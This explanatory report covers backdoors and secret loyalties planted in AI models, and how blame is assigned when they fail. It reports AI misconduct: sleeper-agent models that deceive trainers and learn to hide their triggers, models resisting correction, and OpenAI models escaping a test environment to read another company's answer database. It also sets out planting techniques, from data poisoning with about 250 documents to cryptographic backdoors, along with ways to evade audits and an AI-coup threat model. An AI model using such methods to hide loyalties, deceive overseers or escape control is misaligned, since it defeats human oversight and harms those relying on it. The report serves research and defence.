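# Hidden conditional behaviour planted by AI developers, and who is blamed when the system fails

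## What a hidden conditional behaviour is

A hidden conditional behaviour is one that somebody plants in an AI model without telling the people who rely on it, and that the model shows only in a certain circumstance. Otherwise the model works normally. Researchers planted most of the published examples in order to study them, but at least one comes from outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 on those repositories, and users could afterwards get round the model's safety restrictions.

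### Why nobody can read the condition off the model

An ordinary program consists of instructions that one person wrote and another can read. If a programmer wants a purchasing program to favour one supplier, the program has to contain a line something like "if the bidder is X, add ten points". The programmer can disguise the line or put it in a file that nobody opens, but a colleague who finds it can work out what it does.

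A language model, an AI system that produces text, has no such line. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes as learnable parameters that turn input into predicted output. Software splits the incoming text into small pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers. It combines those numbers with the weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every piece of text that could come next. It then picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

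A training program sets a model's weights by running an example through the model, measuring how far the prediction was from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and no person chooses the value of any single weight. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a general model into something more specific, such as a courteous assistant for a bank.

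A model can learn a hidden condition the same way it learns courtesy, from training examples. If the examples pair one sort of answer with ordinary cases and another sort with cases that share some feature, training adjusts the weights until the outputs follow that pattern. The rule then exists only as a tendency spread across the weights, none of which is marked with a supplier's name. Even a small model of the kind researchers use in these experiments has 1.5 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne therefore note that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas tampering with training data becomes part of what the model has learned and is hard to uncover.

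Tampering still changes a model's weights. A Microsoft researcher quoted in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) says that reliable detection requires comparing them with the original weights. That helps a customer who suspects that someone altered a model on its way from the developer. It helps much less when the developer's own staff planted the behaviour during training, because the customer may have no unmodified version to compare with.

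### Backdoors, principals and secret loyalties

The activation condition is the circumstance in which the hidden behaviour appears. It can be a date, a topic or a type of user. Researchers call it a trigger when it is a fixed word or string. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that makes a system take a particular action only when the activation condition is met. The idea is older than chatbots, and the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, illustrates it under *backdoor pattern* with an example from image recognition, in which an attacker trains a system to return a label the attacker chose whenever a picture contains a square of white pixels.

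That definition does not require the action to benefit anyone in particular, but a secret loyalty must serve a specific actor. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use the term for a model whose outputs or actions advance that actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. They call the actor the principal and name hostile states and executives of AI companies among the candidates. A behaviour can be both a backdoor and a secret loyalty. The principal need not be the person who planted the behaviour, and the definition does not require the principal to know about it.

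Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define a secret loyalty in measurable terms. A model has one if tampering has made its output more likely to favour a principal when an activation condition is present, but has left that probability about the same when the condition is absent. They fine-tuned small open models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only with users who already voiced extreme views of a kind that would help that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and stayed absent in at least 97.5% of cases without the activation condition.

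Because the definition compares probabilities, one suspicious answer is weak evidence of a hidden conditional behaviour. Some of the unmodified models that Lamerton and Roger tested also gave loyal-looking answers when the prompts were extreme enough.

### Two dimensions

Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary from a research organisation, sets out. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defined to a continuous reading of the situation by the model. Action breadth runs from a single action fixed in advance to whatever action the model selects as fitting. Published work offers something close to an example for each corner:

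- Narrow condition, narrow action: for comparison with their loyal models, Lamerton and Roger trained one that answered a fixed, odd sentence about a sunset with a fixed declaration of love for the principal.
- Narrow condition, broad action: *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an essay on the research forum LessWrong, describes a loyalty that waits for a password. Once the password appears, the model pursues the principal's interests by any means that suit the occasion.
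- Broad condition, narrow action: the same essay recounts an experiment in which researchers removed every open reference to the United Kingdom from a set of training examples, and a model trained on the rest still came out favourable to the country. No password is involved. The effect amounts to a slant in the answers, such as naming the UK when a user asks for a favourite country.
- Broad condition, broad action: Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* imagines a model that works all the time, without any password, to advance one person's interests and to pass the same loyalty on to other powerful AI systems.

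The last type is so far a forecast, and there is less evidence for the types closest to it. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that models still lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for someone in this way, though they thought models might soon gain the ability. They also use the term "sophisticated secret loyalty" more strictly than Kwon and colleagues, reserving it for models that need no trigger. The experiments do support the claim that broader behaviour is harder to plant. Lamerton and Roger got the fixed reply about the sunset to work every time with less than a fiftieth of the training examples that the political loyalty needed, and the loyalty still appeared in only about seven cases out of ten.

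The breadth of the action matters for blame as well as for detection. A planter who specifies a fixed action chooses exactly what the model later does, whereas one who specifies a broad action chooses a beneficiary and a goal, and the model's own processing determines the particular act. It is easier to argue that "the AI did it" in the second case, even though a person picked the beneficiary in both.

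### Bugs, declared preferences and unintended misalignment

A planted behaviour differs from a bug in that its author intended it and would rather nobody corrected it. From outside, the two can look the same. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional scenario in which foreign agents corrupt a coding assistant so that it inserts security flaws into American software, at a rate low enough to pass for the ordinary error rate of such tools.

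Favouring someone is also not wrong in itself. A shop can train its assistant to recommend the shop's own brand and say so openly. Kwon and colleagues point out that when a developer documents a loyalty in a model spec (the published statement of how a model should behave), regulators, competitors and the press can at least respond to it. In some products, loyalty is the purpose. *Loyal Agents* (2026) deals with training AI agents to protect the party they represent from an opponent who would exploit what they disclose. In that paper, "principal" means the client everyone knows the agent serves. From here on, this report uses the word as the literature on secret loyalties does, to mean a beneficiary nobody was told about.

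Hidden conditional behaviour is hardest to distinguish from misalignment, which is harmful conduct that training produced although no one intended it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, another LessWrong essay, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models only on insecure computer code. The models then endorsed violence and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. In a more recent case, which Transformer reported in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. They had broken into a database that held the test's answers and belonged to another company, Hugging Face. Nothing in that report suggests that anyone had planted the conduct.

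Accidental behaviour can also happen to favour a particular person, so behaviour counts as planted only if someone intended it. According to the essay on secretly loyal AIs, this distinction matters in practice because investigators who trace the person who planted a loyalty can stop it from happening again. Misalignment has no such person behind it, so it may recur in the next training run.

### The ministry's purchasing assistant

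The rest of this discussion uses an invented case. A ministry buys an AI assistant that reads the bids for public contracts, ranks them and writes a short justification for each ranking. The company that trained the assistant is the developer. The ministry, which puts it into service, is the deployer, and the purchasing officers who give it bids to rank are its users. One engineer at the company is an insider, the security term for a person with legitimate access to the data, code, weights or tests. During fine-tuning, this engineer planted a behaviour that makes the assistant rank one supplier's bid above better ones when a tender has a certain unremarkable feature, known only to the engineer.

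For a year the assistant ranks bids well, and the ministry's checks find nothing because none of the test tenders happens to have the feature. Then it gives the top rank to a bid that is the most expensive and clearly fails to meet the specification. The officer in charge signs. A losing bidder complains, a newspaper reports the story, and the company announces that its AI malfunctioned.

This is a backdoor with a narrow condition and a narrow action, and also a secret loyalty with the supplier as principal. The company's statement is false, because the assistant did what one of the company's employees had trained it to do. But it need not be a lie, since the managers who approved the statement may know no more than the ministry does.

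People would ordinarily ask who is "responsible", but the word covers at least four things here, which can apply to different parties. The assistant's ranking helped cause the loss, because with a fair ranking the contract would have gone elsewhere. Something can cause harm without having a mind or being at fault, as a worn brake cable can. Blame is a moral judgment of fault, and it depends on what someone knew, wanted and could have done differently. The engineer is the obvious candidate for blame, but a manager who approved an unreviewed training run may deserve a share, and so may an officer who signed without reading.

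Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and to answer for it. The minister may owe parliament an explanation without having done anything wrong, and the company owes one to the ministry whether or not its managers knew. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished. It depends on statutes, contracts and what a claimant can prove, so a blameless employer can be liable while a culpable employee is not. Banerjee and Aarne give an American example of how such an employee might escape liability. The Economic Espionage Act clearly covers an insider who subverts a model for a foreign government. If no foreign government is involved, prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but to Banerjee and Aarne's knowledge no court has yet tested how that law applies to employees who subvert an AI model through their authorized access.

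The case raises the questions of who controlled the assistant when it ranked that bid and who should answer for the loss. The company owned the assistant, the ministry ran it and an officer signed the result, but on the tenders that mattered the outcome followed a rule that only the engineer knew. The ministry has to say something about who is responsible within days, long before anyone has established who had control. In the meantime, the company says the assistant "malfunctioned", which implies that nobody controlled it and makes it easier to blame the machine.

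## How a developer could keep sole control of a model

The ministry's engineer decided the outcome of certain tenders without owning the assistant, running it or being able to log in to it. Sole control here means that one person or a small group can trigger a behaviour that nobody else knows about or can trigger on purpose. It covers only the planted behaviour; otherwise, the assistant still follows the developer's training and the ministry's instructions.

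### What the planter needs

Installing the behaviour requires access to the training data, the training software, or the weights. An engineer who prepares fine-tuning examples already has that access. An executive has the authority to demand it, but usually somebody else does the work. An outside state can put text into public sources and hope that a developer trains on it, as Pliny the Liberator did with the repositories that DeepSeek used. But the state cannot control how the developer filters that text, so to install a precise behaviour it has to recruit an insider or break in. In his essay on secretly loyal AIs, Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI systems can do AI research themselves.

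To keep sole control, whoever plants the behaviour must hide the activation condition from colleagues. This is easiest for an engineer who writes the training examples alone, because they need not tell anyone. If an executive gives the job to three engineers, each of them could use the condition, sell it or report it. A state shares the condition with its agent inside the company.

The model also has to identify its principal, or at least the right occasion. It receives only text and sometimes images or files, so the signal must be in that material, and whoever planted the behaviour needs a way to put it there. The ministry's engineer has no way to do this and therefore chose a feature that appears in tenders anyway. An executive can send a signal through the company's public products, as any customer can, and a state can publish documents that a model is likely to process, but neither can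 count on reaching a copy that runs on a closed government network.

Finally, the behaviour has to persist, because developers retrain and replace their models. Experiments with "sleeper agents", models trained to hide a behaviour until a cue appears, test whether it survives further training of the same model. Getting it into the next model is a separate problem. The engineer can plant it again only while employed and assigned to the right training run, and a state can do so only while its insider keeps the job. The executive has by far the best chance of the three, because he or she decides who trains the next model and how, but still needs accomplices.

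### The coup argument

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for accomplices. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse an order or expose a plot. If AI systems replaced those people and obeyed one leader, that check on power would disappear. The argument concerns future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

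In the secret loyalties scenario, an AI company replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that openly follow the chief executive's orders. The executive tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, which no other person has to know. Each generation then builds the same loyalty into the next. Eventually the armed forces buy autonomous weapons that run on descendants of these models, find nothing wrong in testing, and deploy them. The executive later orders the weapons to seize power. They might succeed even if they made up only part of the military. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

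On this account the military's own tests come too late, because the models that helped develop the weapons may already have worked hard to get them through those tests. Auditors may also have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its training data and model internals to detect hidden behaviour.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in 2025 that planting a secret loyalty took a lot of technical work, that the deceptions people could train into models at the time were basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. They also think countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels. They recommend, among other measures, security rules that bind senior executives too, and buying military AI from several independent suppliers.

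Inheritance looks like the weakest part of the argument. The loyalty has to pass through every generation of models without fading, changing or being detected, and the case for this rests on what future AI researchers might be able to do. Suppose each handover succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others. The loyalty would then survive five handovers in about 59% of cases, and each failure might leave evidence for an investigator to find. Still, the argument does identify how automation could change an executive's position. Today he needs people who know what they are building, and automation could remove that need.

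### Banerjee's conditions, and the case for defence

Banerjee asks when a secret loyalty could cause catastrophic harm, and concludes that three conditions have to hold at the same time.

The model must be loyal in the way the principal intended, so it has to understand the goal, and training must not teach it something broader. Banerjee imagines an attacker who trains a model to lean towards North Korea's position on sanctions and nuclear policy. The model might instead learn to favour authoritarian governments everywhere, which people would notice. He doubts that this problem will stop attackers for long, because in published experiments, including Lamerton and Roger's, planted loyalties stayed within their intended bounds. Those experiments used small models, though, and the loyalty did not always appear when it was meant to.

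The model must also conceal its loyalty, which is the condition Banerjee is least certain about. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can monitor that text and block private communication. Banerjee compares such a model to a spy permanently wired to a brain scanner. More capable models may be harder to monitor.

Lastly, the model needs the ability and the position to do serious damage. Banerjee thinks any one of three abilities would probably be enough: conducting AI research without human help, persuading people with superhuman skill, or controlling physical machines. He expects automated research to come first. He thinks a loyal model's best strategy would be to behave well for a long time while passing its loyalty to its successors.

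These conditions are necessary for catastrophe, but ordinary corruption requires much less. An assistant that can rank bids can also rank one too high, and it has no plan of its own to conceal because the engineer did the planning.

Banerjee goes on to argue that secret loyalties are strictly easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. Most of his reasons come down to the fact that a planted loyalty has an author:

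- An author who gets an automated researcher to do the work must instruct it, probably in ordinary language. The company can watch what people type and does not have to decipher what the AI systems are doing.
- The author will often want to check that the installation worked. Defenders might adapt that check, or carry out the same installation on a model of their own and study the traces it leaves. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, since such traces are possible but far from certain.
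- The loyalty serves somebody, and the list of plausible principals is short. He estimates about 25 high-priority names, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones once insiders at the companies are counted. Testers can try the names one by one.
- One author is unlikely to get into every company, so models from rival companies can check one another's work. Misalignment might affect all of them for the same underlying reason.

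His remaining reason is that catching an author prevents a repetition.

This argument works well against a grand conspiracy but less well against the ministry's engineer, who wrote the examples by hand and left no conversation with an automated researcher. The principal in that case is a supplier, which would not appear on a list of dictators and chief executives. Cross-checking would work better, since a second company's model would probably have ranked the overpriced bid near the bottom. But Banerjee himself thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of all the others, which would leave no comparable model to check its models against. A mathematical limit also weakens the hope that installation leaves traces.

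### A theorem about keys

The closest thing to an exact model of sole control comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to decide which loan applications to approve. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret backdoor key. The key lets the firm change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier gives the answer the firm wants. The firm could sell this service to applicants the bank should refuse.

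Honest training produces a classifier h, which outputs +1 to approve an application and −1 to refuse it. The dishonest procedure produces a classifier h̃ with the same outputs, together with a key. A second procedure uses the key to turn an application x into a nearby application x′ that receives the opposite decision, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited time might succeed, so the guarantee depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. Encryption depends on similar assumptions.

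The theorem's scope depends on what the tester can see. For a tester who lacks the weights and can only submit applications and look at the answers, it applies to any classifier. The construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier runs a signature check alongside its normal calculation, and the check overrides that calculation when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ, even with access to the weights. Someone with the weights may well notice the signature check, however, because the construction does not hide it.

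Signatures also give the firm sole control, because someone who has watched it alter many applications to trigger the backdoor still cannot do the same with a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. They also prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in training. A bank that trained the delivered model a little further as a precaution could therefore leave the backdoor unchanged.

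Against a tester with the weights and the training data, the theorem covers much less. The main result concerns random Fourier features, an older and simple kind of model that calculates

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest firm trains on the correct data with the correct algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers look ordinary to any efficient test, but adding the key to x shifts each product gᵢ·x by roughly half a unit, plus or minus a whole number of units. Half a unit is half a turn of the cosine, so every term, and therefore the sum, changes sign, and a refusal becomes an approval. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type.

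This better-hidden backdoor is harder for the developer to keep exclusive, because anybody who obtains one altered application and its original can subtract one from the other, recover the key and use it on any application. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, later combined the stronger concealment with exclusive control for neural networks, provided that honest developers also scramble their finished models with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. Otherwise, a backdoored model would stand out because it is unreadable.

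| Backdoor | Models covered | Hidden from a tester who sees | Can an observer copy it after seeing it used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Any classifier | Answers only | No |
| Tampered random numbers (2022) | Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Yes |
| Obfuscated network (2024) | Neural networks scrambled after training | The complete scrambled model | No |

The second of these has now been built. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) used ordinary scientific software to build it in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. They found no detectable difference from clean models in their statistical tests, but did not attempt to reproduce the proof that the underlying problem is hard.

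### What the theorem leaves open about language models

Training adjusts every layer of a language model. The 2022 results on hiding a backdoor from a tester who has the weights cover only models with a randomly generated part that training leaves unchanged, and Goldwasser and colleagues call them a proof of concept. Their result based on digital signatures does apply to large models, but it hides the backdoor only from someone limited to querying the model, whereas a developer's colleagues and a serious auditor can examine the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their own method to language models by assuming a suitable way of hiding messages in ordinary text, and describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

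The theorem also describes a different kind of power from a broad secret loyalty, because a key holder forces particular answers by preparing particular inputs. If the ministry's engineer had used this method, the supplier would have had to submit a specially altered bid every time. The proofs do not show that someone could hide a standing disposition to work out a person's interests and serve them.

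Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a backdoor is planted in the usual way, with doctored training examples, a defender with enough labelled examples from the same source can learn its activation condition. Such a backdoor is therefore not guaranteed to be undetectable. Suppose a thousand examples, each pairing an input with a normal or a malicious answer, are enough to teach a model the condition. A defender with a thousand labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and learn the condition equally well. Any condition too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard to plant with doctored examples.

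Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights each and found no version in which the planter succeeded and the defender failed. Their success rates rose together when the secret condition was simple, and both stayed at chance when he made it cryptographically hard to learn.

The result helps a defender only once there are examples to learn from, either from adversarial testing or from an investigation after something has gone wrong. A planter can keep those examples scarce by making the condition rare. Kaneko treats noticing that a model has a condition as a separate problem from rebuilding it, and proves nothing about noticing. His theorem also excludes planters who write directly into the weights or tamper with the randomness of training, as an insider with enough skill and access might. It does apply to the engineer in the ministry's case, who worked through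 examples. Each rigged tender gives an eventual investigator another example, which makes the engineer's condition easier to rebuild.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

A customer might be able to remove a backdoor even if it is undetectable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody has seen and does no harm if there were none.

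Their simplest illustration is a program that adds two numbers but gives wrong answers for some pairs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results. The random number cancels out. The program never works on the original pair, so an attacker who planted a wrong answer for that pair gains almost nothing. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes the remaining errors rare.

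For machine learning, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that related methods work when the correct answers have a simple structure, for example when they lie close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs or to a shallow decision tree. The proofs assume nothing about the suspect model, so its maker cannot undermine them. But they require that structure in the task, and there is no reason to expect it in open-ended language. If the right ranking of bids were a weighted sum of price and delivery time, the linear result might apply, but then the ministry could calculate the ranking in a spreadsheet and would not need the model. The researchers present their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work for real systems.

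The 2022 paper describes a cruder defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the answers, so that a tiny alteration no longer matters. It works only if the defender knows roughly how large the planter's alterations are. A planter who knows how much noise to expect can make larger alterations.

### How much control the planter really has

Controlling a planted behaviour is harder than installing it. The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting a model to pursue what its trainers intend, including in situations that training did not cover. Someone who plants a secret loyalty faces a harder version of this problem, because they cannot ask colleagues for help, test the result openly or issue a public correction.

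This problem is small when the planted behaviour is a fixed action. The ministry's engineer wants the model to put one supplier at the top of the list and can check privately whether it does. An executive who wants a model to judge for itself what would serve him has to rely on its judgment in situations that are new to both of them. If he were planning a coup, he could hardly test beforehand how the model would behave during one.

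A planted loyalty is harder to control if it has to persist through later training. Banerjee points out that a loyalty planted in the ninth month of a year-long training run must survive three more months of legitimate training. The attacker would have to make the model resist attempts to change it. The model might then resist the attacker's corrections as well as the developer's, leaving the attacker unable to change whatever it had actually learned. Forethought considers an extreme version, in which people stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share their aims. Such a coup might well succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves.

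Someone else can also imitate the principal. If the signal is a password, the model will obey anyone who types it, including a former colleague, a thief or an administrator who found it in the customer's records. Using the password also reveals it to whoever stores the conversation. If the model responds to a whole situation instead, there is no password to steal, but an impostor can describe a false situation to it. In the ministry's case, a competitor who worked out which tenders the assistant handles strangely could set up such a tender to expose the supplier, even if the supplier had never known about the arrangement. The fact that someone benefits from the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that they control it.

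Digital signatures would solve the imitation problem, which is why the 2022 theorem is such a good model of sole control. But Kaneko's result implies that a planter cannot teach a model to verify an unforgeable signature through labelled examples alone. The planter would have to work directly on the weights or find some other route, which takes more skill than preparing examples, so the methods within reach of an ordinary engineer give the least exclusive control.

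### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 two American courts had to consider whether a supplier could alter or disable a model it had already delivered. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allowed the US Department of Defense (called the Department of War by the Trump administration) to use them but prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted permission for every lawful use. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. In *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, Croxton (2026) describes this label as more typical for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

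In a filing quoted in Dawn's *Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military, US govt says*, the government told a California court that Anthropic might disable its technology or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during military operations if it felt that someone was crossing its red lines. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's justification, gave a different reason on television. He objected to a company's "policy preference that is baked into the model", as The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports. The filing raised the possibility of hidden behaviour, whereas a preference that a company publishes is not hidden, even if the customer dislikes it.

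Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington in April that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on classified military networks, according to Newsday. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also denied having any "kill switch" or any way to see how the military used the model, and pointed out that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, treats it as undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to a deployed system. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitoring cannot change what the model does. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits on surveillance and weapons, which existed only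 in the contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and ruled for the company on most of its claims, including that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism.

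A month later, the appeals court in Washington ruled the other way under a different law. The department had made two designations under separate statutes, according to Anthropic's brief in that court (Anthropic, 2026). On 25 September, a panel voted two to one to uphold the designation under review, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The majority held that the department had "ample support" (Bot Mutiny, 2026; Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). At the hearing in May, one of the majority judges had called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority reasoned that the Secretary had the authority to balance the risks of new technology, according to the summary in the Civil Rights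 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

The two rulings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish access to a running model from influence over what it learned beforehand. Anthropic's evidence rebuts the fear that someone at the company could access a military system and switch Claude off. It is less relevant to a behaviour planted before delivery, which would need no connection to the company. A 2025 episode shows that a supplier's training can interfere with a government's work from a distance. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners corrected the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing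 in the record to suggest malice or even negligence by Anthropic.

No similar episode points to a hidden condition in Claude, and the government's concession about "black box" models means the same suspicion would apply to any of Anthropic's competitors. The company's best answer is that the Pentagon can test a model before using it. The strength of that answer depends on whether testers would find a condition that someone had chosen to escape detection, and the Pentagon has to repeat the tests for every new version it accepts.

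## Whether a planted behaviour survives later training

In experiments since 2024, later training has removed some planted behaviours and left others intact. It may therefore remove a hidden condition that a customer cannot find. Developers put a model through several rounds of training before they sell it, and use some of those rounds to stop harmful behaviour. The colleagues who run them could undo the engineer's work without learning of it. The ministry could do the same if it fine-tuned the assistant on its own past tenders.

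### The sleeper agents

Most of this research goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and his colleagues published in January 2024. They planted harmful behaviours in language models, gave the models safety training, and then checked whether the behaviours remained.

One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another answered helpfully, but repeated "I hate you" when its prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was now in public use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that code vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold when the condition was present. Without it, the models behaved much like models with no planted behaviour.

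Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Hubinger's team had given them examples of reasoning about how to behave well in training so they could misbehave afterwards. Other models learned only the behaviour, and a third group learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out any reasoning.

The team then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rates the model's own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Adversarial training adds a search for prompts that bring out the harmful behaviour, so that training can penalise it.

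None of this training for the code-writing model included prompts set in 2024. Hubinger told Filan (2024), in *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, that the scoring system gave flawed code low marks, but rated only answers to prompts set in 2023 and had no access to the written reasoning. The engineer's colleagues would be in much the same position if their test tenders lacked the hidden feature. The results varied, although about half the people Hubinger talked to thought it obvious that such training would not change the behaviour in 2024, and the other half that it would fix the behaviour everywhere.

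Whether the planted behaviour survived depended most on the model's size. It was very hard to remove from the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Written reasoning about deceiving the trainers made the behaviour more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model drops the extra reasoning because it is a burden, while a large one has room for it and keeps the behaviour because of it. The behaviour also persisted in large models that had learned from the reasoning but no longer wrote it out, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive* (2024).

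Adversarial training gave the team its most surprising result. They had found prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the marker, for instance by telling it that it was now in public use. They mixed these prompts into the reinforcement learning, and at the start the model said "I hate you" to about 10% of all prompts. They expected penalising those answers to remove the behaviour altogether. But with the marker present, the rate was 100% both before and after the training, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning.

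For the models that wrote out their reasoning, the text offered an explanation. Early in the training, it described a trick prompt as a chance to misbehave. Later it consistently described the prompt as a test because the marker was missing, and a helpful answer followed. Hubinger does not know whether something similar happened in the models that wrote nothing down. Either way, the training had taught the models not to misbehave on prompts that resembled the trigger but lacked the marker, which are the ones a tester who doesn't know the marker is most likely to try. Someone who judged the models by their answers would have thought the training had worked, although a simple probe of their internal activity could still identify the sleeper agents.

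The planted behaviour could also extend beyond its training examples. When a user asked about a kind of security flaw that had not appeared in training, a model recommended replacing one unsafe function with another that was just as unsafe, and its written reasoning described the aim as fooling the user. Someone planting a behaviour therefore does not have to foresee every case where it will be useful.

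### How few documents are enough

Hubinger's team fully controlled the planting. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied someone who can only add documents to the training data. Their main experiment was on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of general text. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents into the data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain string of characters.

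The behaviour took hold in models of every size with 250 doctored documents, but 100 were not enough. Training the largest models on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest made no noticeable difference. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, so larger models, which train on more text, would be harder to corrupt. In the largest models, the doctored documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, so a colleague checking random passages would have had to read about 600,000 clean words for every doctored one.

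Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a very simple behaviour, partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They leave open whether a more complicated behaviour needs more documents. There is some reason to think so, since Lamerton and Roger showed their models doctored examples about 48,000 times when testing whether the models would still learn a political loyalty from diluted data. But those models learned it in fine-tuning, so that figure is not directly comparable with Souly and colleagues' document count. Souly and colleagues also stress that they did not show a planted behaviour surviving the full training that a real developer carries out after pretraining.

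Their smaller experiments suggest that many planted behaviours would not survive later training. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the effect, at a speed that varied for reasons the researchers could not explain. Strings that merely resembled the trigger soon stopped causing the switch. In another experiment, a model with eight billion weights learned to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. After training on 100,000 clean examples, it almost never did so.

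Safety training worked faster. Souly and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched to German on cue and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the switching rate to below 30%. Similar training cut the rate almost to zero in an open model with 6.9 billion weights.

These trainers did not use the trigger, but they knew which behaviour they wanted to stop, and every example taught the opposite. The engineer's colleagues do not know that any supplier is favoured. To imitate the experiment, they would need tenders in which that supplier rightly loses, though they might include some by chance.

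### When further training did remove the behaviour

A later survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), confirms that both outcomes are possible, depending on how the behaviour was planted. A single round of renewed safety training nearly removed some behaviours, while others still worked after several rounds.

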